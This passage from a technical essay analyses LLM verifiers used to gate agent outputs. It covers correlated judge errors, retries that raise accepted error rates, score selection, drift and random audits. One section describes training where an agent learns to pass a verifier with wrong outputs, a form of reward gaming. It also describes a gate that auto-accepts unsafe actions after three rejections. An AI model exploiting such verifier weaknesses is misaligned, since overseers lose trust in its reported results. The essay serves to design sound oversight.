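Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The effective number of independent votes among n judges is

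n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, so a gate that accepted every unanimous verdict would be wrong on about 9% of the items it accepted. The reference labels were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

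A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes don't show which model to trust.

Repeating the same check can also make the gate less reliable. Suppose a verifier accepts correct outputs in 90% of calls. Of the wrong outputs, 15% look plausible, and the verifier accepts these in 60% of calls. It never accepts the other wrong outputs. A single call therefore accepts 9% of wrong outputs. A majority vote over many calls accepts almost all correct outputs, but also almost all the plausible wrong ones, which are 15% of wrong outputs. Accepted errors rise by two thirds, while accepted correct outputs rise by only a ninth. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*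 (Iyengar, 2026) proves that, if the agent can make unlimited attempts, extra votes make accepted outputs less reliable whenever accepted errors rise by a larger factor than accepted correct outputs. Real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

### Making the checks more independent

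Choosing a verifier from a different model family is a sensible start. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that verifiers from a different family improved results more than verification by the same model or others in its family.

Low correlation between two verifiers' errors isn't enough if the second verifier is weak. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that two leading models agree on 89% of cases and are wrong in about 6% of those, while a leading model and a small open one agree on only 65% and are wrong in about 7% of those.

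Asking a model about a specific detail can help more than asking it for another opinion on the whole answer. Jin and colleagues have the model find a visible detail that separates the proposed answer from an alternative. In a new session, the model describes that detail without seeing either answer, and the method uses the description to choose between them. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hides the answer. To check the supplier's departure, the verifier could look for sales recorded after the supposed exit date instead of asking whether the supplier left.

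Ordinary code and measurements fail in different ways from language models, so they can catch errors that several models share. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes an earlier system that runs a logic solver only when five models split three to two. This keeps solver runs down, but it misses any error that all five models make, because the solver doesn't run when they agree. A gate also needs to run such checks on some unanimous verdicts.

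Finally, the company can label a random sample of outputs that both verifiers approved and count the errors. This measures the joint error rate without having to assume that the verifiers' errors are independent or estimate their correlation.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Errors get more chances to pass if the gate returns rejected work to the agent. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong outputs has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of accepting one within ten independent attempts at a task the agent can't do.

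Many verifiers are less strict than that. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong agent runs (61%) on retail tasks. It also rejected 16 of 92 correct runs. At a 61% rejection rate, a wrong run has a 78% chance of getting past the verifier at least once in three independent attempts.

The next example shows how retries affect a mixture of tasks. An agent always gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right and can't do the other 200. The verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and sends the rest back to the agent to retry.

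| Attempt | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share wrong, this attempt | Share wrong, all attempts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 20 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 69% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | almost 100% | 14% |

The outputs become less reliable even though the verifier's false acceptance rate stays constant, because the tasks the agent can do leave the loop early and mostly impossible ones remain.

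Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming. They accepted solutions that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a larger hidden set of tests to find the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When a wrong solution cost four times as much as a correct one was worth, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. When wrong solutions cost enough, the best limit was zero. The earlier example costs of F = 20 and G = 1.43 give a ratio of 14, which is higher than any they tested.

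More attempts can't remove the limit set by the verifier. If an attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct outputs and f of wrong ones, it accepts an attempt with probability s = p · a + (1 − p) · f. The chance of ending with a correct accepted output within N attempts is

(p · a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar derives this formula for a fixed task. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, while the first, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, stays the same. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the matching result for a loop that runs until acceptance, which takes 1/s attempts on average.

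Real attempts also depend on each other. On 128 problems from one mathematics dataset, Llama-3-8B's attempts succeeded 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured rates, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to fail if it remains in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with one success rate for the first attempt and another for later ones. With rates of 50% and 30%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 75.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% if the rate stays at 50%.

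Feedback from a poor verifier may not help. Jin and colleagues returned the verifier's verdict and explanation to the model for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

### Limits on later attempts

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of attempts. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a cap of two keeps the accepted error rate below 5%. When a task reaches the cap, the gate should send it to a person or abandon it. In the experiments in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), the system instead automatically accepted an agent's proposed action after three rejections, so an unsafe action could still go through. Only 28 of 2,414 series of rejections reached that limit, but in those cases the verifier returned the same reason all three times, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

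The accept threshold should also rise with the attempt number. In the example, 80% of first attempts are correct. Of the 260 tasks that reach a second attempt, the agent can do only 80, so the base rate falls to 31%. Suppose the company calibrated the verifier on first attempts, and correct and wrong outputs have the same score distributions as they did then. A second attempt that scores 0.95 has only a 68% chance of being correct. For a 95% chance, it needs to score about 0.994.

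A company can avoid this calculation by labelling outputs from each attempt and calibrating them separately. It can also divide an error allowance among the attempts. For example, if the verifier accepts at most 1% of wrong outputs on each of five attempts, the chance of accepting any wrong output on an impossible task is at most 5%. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar division for agents that search repeatedly, with a separately calibrated threshold for each round.

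Iyengar sets the number of attempts and the verifier's strictness from a small labelled trial. On new tasks, success rates were within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting. However, the method maximises correct answers and treats a wrong answer like no answer. A gate with F = 20 would have to penalise errors and would usually stop sooner.

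### Selecting and training on the score

A system can also have the agent make several attempts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the agent always gets 100 tasks right and always fails another 100. The verifier gives a score of 0.95 to 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and 0.05 to the rest. With one attempt per task, 95 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones score 0.95, so the verifier is perfectly calibrated.

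If the agent makes ten independent attempts at each task and the system keeps the best-scoring one, almost all of the 100 correct outputs score 0.95, but so do about 40 wrong ones. Only 71% of the outputs with that score are now correct. Calibrating the scores on selected outputs corrects this. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures calibration only on the answers that its verifier picks.

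Training can have a larger effect, because it changes how the agent works. If the verifier's score is the reward, the agent can earn more by being right more often or by making errors that the verifier doesn't recognise. These two results can look identical to the gate:

| Agent | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
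| Before training | 60% | 10% | 58% | 7% |
| More often correct | 80% | 10% | 74% | 2.7% |
| Better at passing | 60% | 50% | 74% | 27% |

In all three rows, the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs. A company that tracks only the share of accepted outputs would see the same improvement in the second and third rows, although the accepted error rate is ten times as high in the third.

Stroebl and colleagues warn that training a model on an imperfect verifier may teach it to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, but they didn't test this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with tests that sometimes pass wrong solutions. It found no evidence that training teaches models to avoid such solutions, but the experiment was too small to rule out that it does. The effects on later performance differed between model families. The study is weak evidence about how far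 an agent's errors adapt to a verifier, though it gives no reason to expect training to correct for the verifier's mistakes.

On the first set of web tasks from Rosset and colleagues, the most lenient verifier passed almost half of the failures, so training on its verdicts would have rewarded those failures.

A company should keep the gate's verifier out of training and use a different one for rewards. Because verifiers share errors, people also need to label a new sample of accepted outputs after each round of training. Developers shouldn't use those labels for training or for choosing between agents.

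### A new agent, new work or new sources

Calibration is specific to one combination of agent, verifier, tasks and sources, which is why the accepted error rate could more than double when Alves and Vermeersch moved their classifier to new datasets. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 92% accuracy on one set of paired answers but only 71% on another, which was about safety. Their errors on the safety set had a correlation of 0.60, so checking whether the judges agreed would have given little warning of errors.

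A better agent can also make the verifier less effective. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them, and found that errors by stronger models were harder to detect. A strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, without the contradictions common in weak models' answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled nearly everything as correct and missed errors by stronger models.

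The overall effect depends on how often the new agent is wrong. If its share of wrong outputs falls from 20% to 10%, but the verifier's false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 20%, the gate still accepts 20 wrong outputs per thousand outputs. The company gets more correct work, but if it assumed the false acceptance rate was unchanged, it would expect only 10 accepted errors per thousand.

Adding sources can raise scores without improving the outputs. If the company adds a folder of press releases, the verifier may find text that supports a supplier's exaggerated sales claim where it previously found nothing. None of the studies discussed here measures a working gate's calibration before and after such a change, or before and after replacing only the agent's model. How much calibration is lost therefore has to be measured case by case.

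### Detecting the change

The scores themselves can't show that they have become inaccurate, but the random audits of accepted outputs described earlier can.

Suppose 3% of accepted outputs are normally wrong, and the company labels 100 accepted outputs each month and investigates if it finds seven or more errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, there is about a 3% chance of a false alarm each month, and about a 32% chance of at least one in a year. If the rate rises to 8%, the company has a 70% chance of noticing in the first month and a 91% chance within two. A smaller rise takes longer to detect or needs a larger sample.

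When the date of a change is known, the company can use the kind of running ratio that E-valuator applies to an agent's steps. The ratio starts at 1 with the first labelled output after the change. To distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 3%, the company multiplies the ratio by 0.08/0.03, or 2.67, for each wrong output and by 0.92/0.97, or 0.95, for each correct one. It ends automatic acceptance when the ratio reaches 20, which, as in E-valuator, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the true error rate is 8%, reaching 20 takes a little over a hundred labels on average.

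After a planned change, it is safer to send all outputs to human review until enough labels support the old threshold or a new one. Kiyani and colleagues' method, which adjusts thresholds after each audit, can also respond to changes, but it needs many audited errors.

A sample of all accepted outputs can miss a problem that affects only a small share of them. If 5% of accepted outputs rely on a new source collection, a monthly sample of 100 contains only about five of them. The company should sample these outputs separately. If 20% of them are wrong, it can expect to find about ten errors by labelling 50.
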